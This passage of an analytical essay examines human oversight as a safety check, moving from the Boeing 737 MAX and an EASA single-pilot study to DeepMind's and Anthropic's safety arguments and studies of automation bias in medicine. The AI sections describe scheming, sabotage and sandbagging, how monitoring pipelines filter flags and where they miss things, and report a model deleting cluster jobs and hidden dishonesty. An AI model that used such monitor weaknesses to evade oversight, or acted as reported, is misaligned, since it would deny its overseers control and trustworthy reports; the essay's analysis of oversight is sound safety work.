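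A late design change made the assumption more dangerous. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Even a very slow pilot would have had only a small movement to correct each time under the old limit, but the new one allowed the stabiliser to keep moving for about nine seconds. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its category unchanged, but JATR found that some certification documents did not reflect the new design.

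### What Boeing's simulator tests showed

Boeing had seen a pilot respond slowly years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an internal email of November 2012 about two company pilots who had faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a steadily tightening turn. One, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and rated the result catastrophic. The engineer who wrote the email asked colleagues whether they should plan for a catastrophic outcome, because some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough.

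Two pilots are too few to show how often airline crews would be slow, but their results show that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time. A manufacturer should at least have responded by testing more people. Boeing did not give the result to the FAA or to airlines, and it had no legal duty to do so. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* (2020). But the test result comes from Boeing's own records, so it does not depend on the committee's politics.

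The simulator tests that Boeing used to classify the hazard were also easier than the real failure. As at the Salem nuclear plant, the crews never faced the hardest version of the task. Boeing's engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that the sensor would set off.

### What the crews faced

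Three crews are known to have met the failure in service. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off in Indonesia with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, a warning that normally means the aircraft is about to stall. The displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three emergency checklists and flew to their destination, trimming by hand.

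On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew faced the same combination of warnings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered every push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight gave a reading 59 degrees too high. The FAA had already issued an emergency instruction describing the failure and the procedure pilots should use. Judging by the flight data, the crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS acted once more.

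One crew in three landed safely, so by the nuclear regulator's standard the response was feasible but not reliable. An overseer can also choose the right action and still fail, because by the time the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, switching it off was not enough to restore normal control.

### How the two halves came apart

The NTSB concluded that, during certification, Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. JATR found that nobody had assessed MCAS under section 25.1302, the certification rule on whether trained crews can use the equipment safely, or designed human-factors tests for it.

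Pilot licensing failed because the people responsible for it did not know the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification. In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' operating manual. The FAA board that decides what training a new model requires was therefore not fully aware of the software and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Pilots could hold a valid type rating and pass every check without knowing that MCAS existed.

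Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed in 2016 whether a faulty sensor might trigger MCAS repeatedly, and they decided that crews could manage with techniques they already knew. But an unintended activation came with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings, which do not normally accompany a runaway stabiliser, so pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. Existing training might have been enough if the activation had looked like an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

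Some people blamed the crews' training instead. Daniel Carey, then president of the union that represents American Airlines pilots, told Congress that nobody had grounds to claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. JATR noted that American airlines generally had to hire pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let co-pilots fly with only a commercial licence. But Boeing sold the aircraft worldwide, and its assumption that pilots would act immediately did not allow for these differences. If experience mattered that much, the safety argument should have specified it. JATR also found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA pilots who evaluated training were representative of the pilots who would fly the aircraft.

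### What regulators changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, but most of the changes reduced what the aircraft required of its crew.

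The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. In 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309 and replaced its 1988 guidance on it. JATR, which called the old guidance "geriatric", had urged the agency to do so.

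Progress on assumptions about pilots is harder to see. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses and then write those methods into its rules. JATR asked for response times based on scientific studies, and for clearer guidance on whether manufacturers may apply section 25.1302 only to the parts of an aircraft they have changed. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which predates both crashes, is still the active guidance on that section.

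### EASA's study of flying with one pilot

European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot control the aircraft during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Airlines could then fly long routes with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

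Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared the proposal with current practice in each of several scenarios, such as an onboard fire, a sick passenger, bad weather ahead and a pilot collapsing. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. The experiments covered fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking) in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and equipment failures in an A350 simulator. In the version of the proposal they tested, one pilot was away from cockpit duties for up to 150 minutes, including a 15-minute recovery period after waking.

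The results were mixed. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether one pilot had been resting or both had been on duty. But they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, and many did not stick to the recovery period, which some pilots considered unrealistic in an emergency. A lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

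These experiments can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are. According to EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, there were too few participants for the results to have any statistical relevance. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some systems that would support a lone pilot.

The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, so this conclusion did not mean that the proposal had been shown to be unsafe. Much of the difficulty came from work the second pilot does without special equipment or a formal task. A co-pilot notices when a colleague sweats, closes their eyes or makes an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. The sensors the researchers reviewed were slower and less accurate. A co-pilot also checks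 the other pilot's decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this check.

The pilots' federation IFALPA welcomed the conclusion and doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the study supports its specific concerns about workload, fatigue and incapacitation. EASA plans to concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and would consider smaller crews only after it had proof of the technology's benefit on those flights. An organisation that wanted to replace one of two human reviewers with an AI system could similarly run the system alongside both reviewers until it had evidence of what the second reviewer contributed.

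### How far the comparison with AI holds

A type rating works best when the aircraft changes little, its main failures are known, and a simulator can reproduce them. AI systems meet these conditions less well than aircraft do.

The developer of an AI model may update it several times a year, and an overseer who has learned where the old version goes wrong may then look for errors in the wrong places. If a hospital's scan-reading tool changed every two months and the hospital tested its radiologists once a year, they would work with six versions but be tested on only one. Airline pilots are also checked yearly, but their aircraft has usually changed little since the previous check.

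AI errors are also harder to list in advance. Pilots memorise a procedure for a runaway stabiliser because engineers identified that failure long ago. A language model may fail in a way nobody has seen before, and it can give a false answer that looks just like a correct one, with no alarm to start a procedure.

Simulation is partly easier for AI, because a hospital can run its actual scan-reading software on old scans instead of imitating it, then show the results to a radiologist. Choosing which errors to include is difficult. A test built from known mistakes may be a poor measure of how well people will catch new ones, just as the 747 pilots' success with familiar emergencies poorly predicted how they handled surprises.

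These differences weaken the case for copying pilot licensing outright. People could trust a certificate for AI overseers because of aviation's reputation, without comparable evidence to support that trust. JATR put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, but that record reflects aircraft design, maintenance and air traffic control as well as pilots' checks, so we can't assume that a similar licence would bring similar results elsewhere.

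The MAX is still a good reason to borrow the method, because aviation faced much the same problems there as AI does. The software changed during certification, pilots encountered the failure in a form their training did not cover, and the simulator tests left out what made it confusing. Several ordinary steps could have exposed the problem, and none of them requires a system that never changes or a complete list of failures.

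A safety case could first state exactly what the overseer is expected to do. For the hospital, the expectation might be that a radiologist will notice a missed bleed on the first reading and telephone the ward within ten minutes (an illustrative figure). Evaluators could then test this with ordinary radiologists on ordinary shifts, with the usual interruptions and no warning about which scans contain errors. JATR recommended that manufacturers also test what happens when pilots do not respond as expected. The hospital could likewise test how much harm follows if the call comes after an hour or never comes.

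The people who train overseers would need to know about every change to the system, including those its engineers consider minor. JATR asked for this in aviation because engineers' judgements about what mattered had helped keep MCAS from the FAA's training board. A hospital could give its radiologists a short test on each new version of an AI tool before continuing to claim credit for them. A recency rule could also require radiologists to read a minimum number of scans without the tool, since people can lose skills they no longer use.

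Such a qualification should count only for the versions and kinds of error that the tests covered. For anything else, the hospital, like the manufacturers that approached EASA, would have to show that its arrangement was safe before relying on it.

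## What do AI developers' safety arguments now claim for human oversight?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument that AI models working inside the company are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both arguments rely partly on oversight by the company's own staff. At Anthropic, for example, employees review the code a model writes, approve some of its commands, read records of what it did and report anything odd. Outside reviewers have examined both companies' arguments, but unlike the NRC or the FAA, they could not withhold approval.

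### DeepMind's assumption about oversight

In their 2025 safety case, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a model would need both stealth to match the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own circumstances, known as situational awareness. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The first step depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the business. If staff oversee an AI model at least as well, the model would need to be as stealthy as those people to cause severe harm. The pass mark for the tests therefore depends on this assumption about oversight. If staff oversee AI less closely than they oversee one another, a less stealthy model could cause severe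 harm, and a model's failure to match the stealthiest humans would be less reassuring.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Their backgrounds were in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published material. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

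### Five objections

The reviewers challenged the assumption about oversight on five grounds:

- DeepMind described the oversight only in the abstract. It did not define who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene or how staff would shut the model down.
- DeepMind asserted that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but did not demonstrate it. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.
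- AI models differ from employees. They can work faster and on a larger scale, they can produce more than people can realistically read, and many copies of a model may share the same fault.
- Oversight is likely to be weaker in practice than on paper. Companies have economic reasons to review less, they are unlikely to add reviewers as fast as AI adds output, and people check a system less as they come to trust it.
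- Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, fatigue from repeated alerts, time pressure and persuasion by the model. They may also misunderstand what the model has access to.

The historical examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest. Under the definition they adopted, an incident is severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's outage qualifies, since it caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million does not. DeepMind had elsewhere defined severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and neither case comes close to that. Still, both show that a dangerous change can get past ordinary controls even when nobody tries to hide it.

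The most direct evidence about overseers comes from DeepMind's own tests. In an exercise on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers thought the exercise was a poor measure of a model's stealth because the results might instead reflect persuasive skill, weak oversight or time pressure on the people involved, all of which matter for a safety case that relies on human overseers.

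The reviewers added that the quality of oversight may change over time. If AI models help write the software that later monitors AI models, the monitoring is no longer an independent check.

### The doubts DeepMind had already listed

The reviewers attached six defeaters to the part of the argument that rests on oversight. DeepMind had itself listed five of them. It noted that a model might have coding or hacking skills its reviewers can't comprehend, might act faster than people can, and might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee. It also noted that staff might oversee AI less well than they oversee people, especially when AI produces large volumes of code, and that economic incentives might discourage a company from paying for stronger oversight.

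In the sixth defeater, which was new, the reviewers objected that DeepMind had assumed its overseers would perform well without giving any evidence. Overseers might be tired, approve actions late, or lack the context to distinguish scheming from normal behaviour. The reviewers suggested that DeepMind measure how well its human overseers and automated monitors do in realistic conditions, including against a model that is trying to deceive them.

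DeepMind considered its five doubts about its safety case important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that if DeepMind was accepting these doubts as residual risks, it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The reviewers also said that safety-critical industries require assurance that people in safety roles are competent, and that AI safety evaluation has no comparable framework. They mainly meant the people who produce and maintain safety cases. For instance, DeepMind had warned readers to take the human scores it used for comparison "with a pinch of salt", and the reviewers thought competence checks should have caught such weaknesses before anyone relied on the results. The gap also affects overseers, because a company that wanted to certify its code reviewers as competent to catch a model's sabotage would have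 no established standard to test them against.

### What Anthropic counted on in February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) serves much the same purpose as a safety case, though it is not called one. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "very low but not negligible". It based this conclusion on its experience with earlier models, tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour, limits on the model's abilities, and safeguards. It considered eight routes to catastrophe and rated monitoring and related safeguards as weak protection against three and moderate protection against five.

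People contributed to these safeguards in three main ways.

**Noticing odd behaviour.** Employees who use the models report surprising behaviour through a button in the software or on internal message channels, especially in their first few days with a new model. Anthropic said it had made only a modest effort to evaluate how reliable these reports were, and was not confident that it would hear about every important kind of problem.

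A person must review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure, and some research code, before it enters the company's shared codebases. Another Claude model also reviews the changes but cannot block them.

**Approving commands.** Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually has to ask before it runs a command that its user has not already permitted. Anthropic acknowledged that users show little caution when they answer, probably because almost none of the commands they check are malicious. That explanation fits experiments in which people pay less attention when errors are rare. Most users let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking, although employees often skim or read the results.

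These admissions make the argument more credible because a reader can see how far to rely on each check. In the formula from the first section, automatic approval reduces this check's coverage to zero for the actions approved that way, and careless approval reduces detection for the rest.

### From 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.5 to monitor Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, and a third step summarised the remaining flags. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags raised.

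Some proposals for controlling AI systems likewise screen output by machine and reserve scarce trusted reviewers for the most suspicious cases, which assumes that those reviewers judge correctly. Anthropic tested the monitor at the start of its process, which flagged 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle sabotage and did at least as well on three smaller sets. It did not test the model that discards false alarms, or the whole process from the first flag to the researcher's verdict. It gave no figure for how often the researcher recognises sabotage in a transcript, and had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would expose a misaligned model.

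The missing figure could change the result considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that the automated steps show the researcher 70% of harmful actions and that staff can reverse 90% of those the researcher recognises. If the researcher recognises 90% of the actions shown, staff can reverse about 57% of all harmful actions. If the researcher recognises only 40%, staff can reverse about 25%. The monitor's test scores would be the same in both cases.

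Experience has not shown how skilled the researcher is either. Neither employees nor the automated monitor had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. This is reassuring about the model, but it means the researcher had not been tested on a serious case.

### Why a low catch rate might be enough

Anthropic's best defence is that its overseers do not have to catch everything. A few unmistakable discoveries of misbehaviour could lead the company to withdraw a model, change it substantially or watch it much more closely. Anthropic argued that catching even a small percentage of targeted attempts to sabotage safety research would probably prevent a catastrophe, because staff would search for the others and could undo most of the damage.

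Arithmetic supports this if the model makes many attempts. A reviewer who catches only one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, and an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But these figures assume that the reviewer's chances of catching each attempt are independent. If the reviewer does not know what a certain kind of sabotage looks like, the twentieth example may be no easier to spot than the first, so the problem of dependence between checks also applies to repeated checks by one person.

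In April, Anthropic added a mathematical argument that a model that misbehaved would probably do so more than once. If a model has many opportunities to misbehave and acts on each with the same small probability, the chance that it misbehaves exactly once is at most about 37%. Anthropic pointed out that the model is therefore more likely to misbehave either never or at least twice.

However, that remaining 63% includes about 37% in which the model never acts, leaving only 26% in which it acts at least twice. If the model acts at all, the chance that it acts only once is about 58%. This is a worst case, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would match that probability so precisely. It is therefore plausible that there would be several chances to catch a misbehaving model, but this calculation does not establish that. Repeated chances also do not help if the first act does irreversible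 damage.

### What changed in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Staff gave this more capable model more autonomy than any earlier one, often for tasks lasting hours or a day. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the current rigour of these processes would not be good enough for more capable models.

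Researchers now read about 50 records of the model's work a week by hand. Anthropic also tested a later filtering step by inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had staged misbehaviour, into a day's ordinary traffic. The filter picked out four of them. These were seeded errors in the sense used earlier, but they tested only the software. With only five transcripts, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

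Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing clusters. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the later steps did not pass them to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed those steps to look for routes to catastrophe. Even a highly skilled researcher could not have assessed incidents they never received. The same process did reveal several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

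Anthropic also changed its ratings of monitoring. Six of the eight routes to catastrophe appear in both documents. Anthropic rated monitoring as a moderate protection on four of those six in February, but on only two in April.

In April, however, Anthropic gave more credit to its employees' distrust of the model as a protection against sandbagging, the one of the six routes in which a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. It rated its staff's limited trust in the model as a moderate protection, whereas in February it had rated its limited dependence on AI as a weak one. It explained that employees know the model's common mistakes, such as writing insecure code or overstating research results, and so usually review its work. This explanation describes how people work but gives no measurement of how often they catch such mistakes. Anthropic expects the protection to weaken as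 models become more reliable and people find less reason to check them.

Anthropic kept human review of code but no longer listed human approval of commands among its measures for blocking harmful actions. For its most autonomous agents, it relied on isolated computing environments or on automatic classifiers that block some commands. The argument is sounder without a check that it had already called weak. But Anthropic's April account of monitoring also left out February's explanation that people become careless when they see almost nothing malicious, and that explanation applies to code reviewers too.

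### What changed in August

Anthropic published its next full report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues this separately for reversible and irreversible harms. The distinction matters for human overseers because reading a transcript a week later can help only with reversible harms. For severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had failed to discover, it claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely"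 to work.

Code review was still among the safeguards that block harmful actions. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says one of the company's failures was that agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions in one instance.

### METR's reviews

The independent evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times. In March 2026, it reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, nearly identical to the corresponding part of the February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the tests of the model's behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public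 use for weeks without a major incident.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training that makes models better behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

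Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions. They began working with Anthropic before it announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

In February, Anthropic said that the limits of its model's abilities were central to many of its safety arguments. If those limits are the main reason the risk has been low, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that the overseers are effective, and Anthropic will need more from them as its models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models in use by July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.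 Faster research would also give reviewers more to check.

### Training, tested skill and workload

AI developers give brief answers to the questions a nuclear regulator would ask about human overseers: who they are, how the company trained them, what they can demonstrably do and how much other work they have on the same shift.

| Argument | Training | Tested skill | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2025 | Reviewers' roles left undefined | No evidence of reviewers' performance | Large volumes of AI-written code listed as an unresolved doubt |
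| Anthropic, February 2026 | None described for code reviewers, users who approve commands or the researcher who reads transcripts | Software tested, people not | Summaries and about 20 transcripts a week for the researcher, no figure for code review |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Staff's familiarity with the model's common mistakes | Software tested, people not | About 50 records a week read by hand, no figure for code review |

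None of the eight claims in Anthropic's August argument is specifically about the competence of the people who review its models' work.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns code review. Anthropic requires it before a change enters the shared codebase, and it covers most of the code that could affect future models. A reviewer who recognises a harmful change can refuse it, so the probability of intervention should be high. Yet in its February and April accounts of the safeguard, Anthropic did not report how many changes an engineer reviews in a day, how long each review takes or what share of planted flaws reviewers find.

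The researchers who read transcripts would be easier to test, because Anthropic already has most of what it needs. It could let staged transcripts like the five from April continue past the filter to a researcher who does not know they are coming, and record how many the researcher recognises.

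## How often do trained people catch an AI system's errors?

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic gave a figure in its published safety arguments for how often its reviewers catch a model's errors. Medical researchers have measured a similar rate. They show doctors cases with a known diagnosis, along with an AI system's opinion that is sometimes wrong, and count how often the doctors still reach the right diagnosis when the opinion is wrong. In some experiments doctors do so for only one wrong opinion in five, and in others for two in three.

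### Hits, misses and false alarms

For an overseer, objecting to wrong AI output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and objecting to sound output is a false alarm. The formula in the first section uses the hit rate as its detection probability and leaves out false alarms.

Signal detection theory separates two things that a single accuracy score mixes together. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong output from sound output. The other is willingness to object, which depends on the person's criterion, meaning how much evidence of a problem they want before they object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

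sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A lower c means the person objects more readily.

| Illustrative radiologist | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
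| Third | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The second radiologist catches more errors than the first but is no better at telling them from correct readings. Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 scans a year and gets 100 wrong. The second radiologist would catch ten more errors than the first and raise 990 more false alarms. The third would catch the same ten extra errors with no more false alarms than the first.

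How readily an overseer should object depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In a simplified version of the rule, the overseer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from wrong output as from sound output:

β = (share of output that is sound ÷ share that is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one output in 100 is wrong and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, β is 99, and the overseer should accept most of the outputs they doubt. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, β is 1. An organisation that penalises reviewers for delays therefore gives them a reason to miss more errors, even if their skill stays the same.

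People can reject most of an AI system's wrong answers and still be poor at telling when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. People kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two cases, of only about 0.4, so the 80% mostly reflects people's reluctance to change their minds.

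AI models acting as overseers can also reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on checking another system's restaurant recommendations. The models caught nearly every planted error, but one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of the system's checks.

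### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptured knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

The result looks different once the readings are divided by whether the AI was right. The figures below follow from the study's counts.

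| Readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 96% |
| AI right (91% of readings) | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong (9% of readings) | 77% | 67% |

A safety case that used 96% as the detection probability would imply that clinicians miss four of every 100 AI errors, but in the experiment they missed 33 of every 100. The AI still helped overall, correcting 833 readings and misleading clinicians in 132, but those 132 made up almost half of the remaining mistakes. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them, so an overseer's own confidence is poor evidence that they catch the AI's errors.

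Many studies of AI assistance report only overall accuracy. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. This improvement is a good reason to use the assistant, but a hospital could not use either figure to predict how often its physicians would reject a wrong suggestion.

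### How far wrong advice pulls doctors

The largest effect comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

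| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the AI product and chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict what would happen with a real tool in a clinic. But they show that radiologists who perform almost identically when the AI's advice is right can differ greatly when it is wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on correct output would miss these differences.

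Other experiments had similar results. *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. Their accuracy was 85% to 93% when the advice was right and 24% to 26% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation prevented the drop. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

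*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026) found much less harm. Doctors made 1,300 assessments of ear images, giving one diagnosis before they saw the AI's and another afterwards. They corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the doctor's correct first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so wrong advice cannot explain the change. Automation bias could explain at most the other 13. Doctors who commit to a diagnosis first may be harder to mislead, but the tasks and AI systems also differed between these studies, which could explain the lower harm.

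Experts do better than novices in most of this research, but wrong AI advice still misleads them. In the knee study, it misled specialists an average of 1.6 times each, specialist trainees 3.1 times and clinicians from outside the specialty 4.5 times. In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 34% of the time when it disagreed with theirs, and junior residents 20%. The professors were also right more often after rejecting it, with a correct final diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, compared with eight of 48 for the junior residents. Telling junior residents to reject the AI's diagnosis more often would therefore not have made their rejections as accurate as the professors'.

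### Code review

Anthropic's safety argument relies on people who review AI-written code, but few controlled experiments have tested such reviewers. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review of generated code and rated it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a study in which 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests. These findings suggest that reviewers have many errors to find and may not look hard for them, but they don't show what share of the errors reviewers catch.

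Experiments with AI reviewers at least show that detection rates depend heavily on the kind of error. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), each test used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a search loop that stopped at the wrong point, in every run. The researchers then planted bugs that broke a field's conventions, which a reader could not work out from the code alone. One function divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days. Across four models, detection of such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the model family.

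Human reviewers would probably show a similar gap, because a good programmer who has never worked in insurance has little reason to question a 365-day year. A company that tested its reviewers on textbook bugs and then relied on them to catch subtle sabotage would repeat the mistake made at the Salem nuclear plant.

### Does training against automation bias help?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that overseers benefit inconsistently from training and from seeing how confident the AI is. The knee study used both methods. Before the test, the researchers told clinicians how well the AI had performed, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The clinicians still made more mistakes on low-confidence diagnoses. Since every clinician received the warning, the study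 cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

The wording of a warning appears to matter. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments in which people searched for cancers with a computer's help. In the first, telling them about the tool's benefits or drawbacks made no difference. A stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance in the second experiment and in the third, where cancers were rarer. Participants took the test soon after the warning, so the result is weak evidence that a yearly course would reduce over-reliance among a company's overseers.

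Changing the procedure may work better than warning people. In separate laboratory experiments, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw both at once, with no increase in false alarms. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead would have prevented 42% of the misleading events and lost only 3% of the corrections. That estimate comes from a simulation using the same readings, and nobody repeated the test with the diagnoses hidden.

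### When the computer misses a cancer

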